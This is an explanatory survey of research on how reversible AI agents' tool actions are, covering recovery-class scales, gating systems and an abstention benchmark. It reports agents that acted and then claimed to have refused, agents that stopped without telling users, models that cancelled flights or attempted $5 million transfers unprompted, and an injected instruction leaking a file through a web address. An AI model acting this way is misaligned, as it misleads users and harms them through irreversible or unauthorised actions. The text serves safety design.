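Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish four kinds of action. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. An agent that books a ticket can compensate by cancelling it for a fee. A settled payment, or the deletion of data that exists nowhere else, can be neither undone nor compensated for. If the user changes their mind after a booking, the fee is due however well the agent plans afterwards. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only different tools or a different order of work can reduce such costs, for example by adding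 a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a similar scale with five classes in November 2026.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
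| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling a booking for a fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Another person, or effort without a known limit | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| R4 | No remedy exists | Sending a document to outsiders | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or used the changed state. A backup can restore a deleted web page, but it can't make readers forget a page the agent published by mistake. Any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

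Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, but these labels are uncertain drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, with an AI system proposing most of the new ratings. The new ratings matched the drafts for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67. The draft and new ratings differed partly because they sometimes rested on different assumptions about who might see the change or carry out the recovery.

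The right class can also depend on circumstances that can't be inferred from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored it from an editor with formatting. If the page saved every change locally, the text survived in all three. An agent that looks up "close tab" in a list therefore can't tell whether closing the tab will destroy a draft.

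### Undoable steps that add up to a doomed state

The class of a single action is not enough to identify a point of no return, which depends on everything the agent can still do. In Pandya and colleagues' second test, an agent has to bring a shopping cart under a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains five items at $12 and five at $8. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. Each time the agent removes a cheap item instead, the lowest total it can still reach rises by $4. After two such mistakes the lowest total is $48, and after three it is $52, so the agent can no longer meet the budget even though it has two removals left.

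The agent can easily undo each removal by putting the item back. But if putting an item back also counts as one of the five changes, undoing a mistake uses up changes the agent needs to get under the budget. A system that checked only whether each change had an inverse would approve all three mistakes.

ReGuard met the budget from seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model from which Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard met it from five. With only eight carts, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate, so the test can't rank methods that perform similarly.

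Steps that change nothing individually can together have an irreversible effect. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then open a web page, both of which are R0. If a malicious instruction has made the agent put the file's contents into the web address, the site's owner now has them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use a rule that considers the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, every call that could send information out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

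The session rule was applied to recorded runs from two existing benchmarks. The action that carried out the attack could be identified in 29 successful attacks. The session rule would have required approval before all 29 of these actions, while a rule requiring approval for every action that changes something would have caught 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating web pages as a possible leak. Nobody reran the agents, so the result doesn't show whether a person would have refused approval.

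Conversely, an irreversible step can be harmless. An agent that emails a customer the delivery date at its user's request can't take the message back, but no failure follows from it. The email is in R4 because outsiders receive it, but sending it leaves the agent inside the viability kernel.

### Finding a way back before acting

Auto-GCAS, the ground-collision system for fighter jets, leaves the pilot in control as long as it can predict a recovery that works. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to agents that call tools. Before an action that changes something, the system searches for a sequence of further actions that would undo it. If it finds none that is good enough, it refuses the action.

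The search relies on rules that a person has written for each tool and on a record of the current state of the customer's account. A step with an exact inverse gets a score w, the rule writer's confidence in the rule. If the inverse works only under some condition, the step gets w when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A step that the agent can only compensate for gets

w × (1 − loss)

where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 for what the customer doesn't get back. Irreversible steps and those with effects outside the system get zero. The score of a whole sequence is that of its weakest step, and the system refuses anything below 0.80. Suppose the rule for cancelling a booking has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2. The score is then 0.76, so the agent can't make the booking.

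When the system refuses, it reports which step had the lowest score, which lets a person check the reason. It doesn't run its proposed recovery plan in a simulator first, so a mistake in the rules can lead it to propose one that doesn't work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 with the two stronger ones. For the shop, it fell with five of the six models, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 with gpt-oss-120B.

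One possible explanation is that weak agents make many mistakes for the gate to stop, while strong agents mostly propose actions the customer wants. The experiment can't confirm this, because the reward doesn't count prevented harm. A refusal can also raise the reward by stopping an unnecessary action. The score also doesn't depend on what the customer asked for, so an irreversible order gets zero even if the customer has read the terms and agreed to them.

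### Acting first and refusing afterwards

An agent also has to recognise when it should not act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer systems. The tasks in each pair differ by one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent should carry out the first task and refuse or ask for clarification in the second. It passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

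The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models handled 81 percent of the tasks they should carry out and 59 percent of those they should not. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models have appeared since.

The next table shows what the agents did in the tasks that they should have refused.

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no critical action and refused or asked | 59.9% |
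| Took no critical action but never told the user | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without refusing | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

In the 115 runs in the last row, the agent acted, but its final message read like a correct refusal. This is the reverse of the Replit agent's error, because the user believes that nothing has happened when something has. Even if the system allows 48 hours to undo the action, the user has no reason to do so. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made this error in about one in ten of the runs in which the task was to change something. Liu and colleagues detected it by comparing the agent's final message with a log of its tool calls.

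In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which left the traveller without a seat. If they had checked the rebooking instructions first, they could have asked about the contradiction while the traveller still had the old booking. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

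When the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started a task, it was already visible in a tool's output in 74 percent of the failures, so a lack of information was not the main cause. The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of such tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that were only requests for information.

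### Stopping, undoing, compensating and asking a person

Stopping is safe when nothing changes while the agent waits. An agent that has not yet cancelled the flight can stop safely, but a moving car needs a recovery action. Stopping halfway can also be worse than never starting, since a traveller whose ticket has been cancelled needs the agent to continue. If the agent stops without telling anyone, as in 17.8 percent of the runs above, the user may not find out until the flight has left.

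Undoing an agent's action can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, and then somebody else added a separate paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy removed both the edit and the new paragraph in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit, but when both changes were on the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to sort out. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created by mistake also deleted a row that somebody had added later. Other people's later changes may therefore make an exact undo impossible, even if the agent does nothing in the meantime.

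Compensation leaves a loss, but the agent can avoid adding to it. Suppose it has searched for flights, booked one for Thursday and emailed the hotel when the traveller decides to leave on Friday. In a method by Zhai and colleagues, the agent looks for the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly undone, which here is the booking. It keeps the search results, pays to cancel the flight, sends the hotel a correction and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs of simulated tasks, this produced results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. The traveller owes the cancellation fee whichever method the agent uses.

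If an agent asks before it acts, a person can authorise the step or supply missing information. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose three conditions for a pause. The agent should pause if a required detail is missing, as when a user writes "give Sarah a bonus" without an amount or a surname. It should also pause if it can't confirm something the action depends on, and then make one further check before handing over to a person. Finally, it should pause for explicit approval before any step that creates a commitment or has a large effect. A program outside the model enforces the pauses. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the program blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the scenarios where they had permission to act.

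Frequent approval requests take up people's time and may lead them to approve without reading. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings of ordinary work, the session rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 runs. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. People also need to know what the system can restore. If the agent describes a deletion as reversible when no backup exists, they may approve it for that reason.
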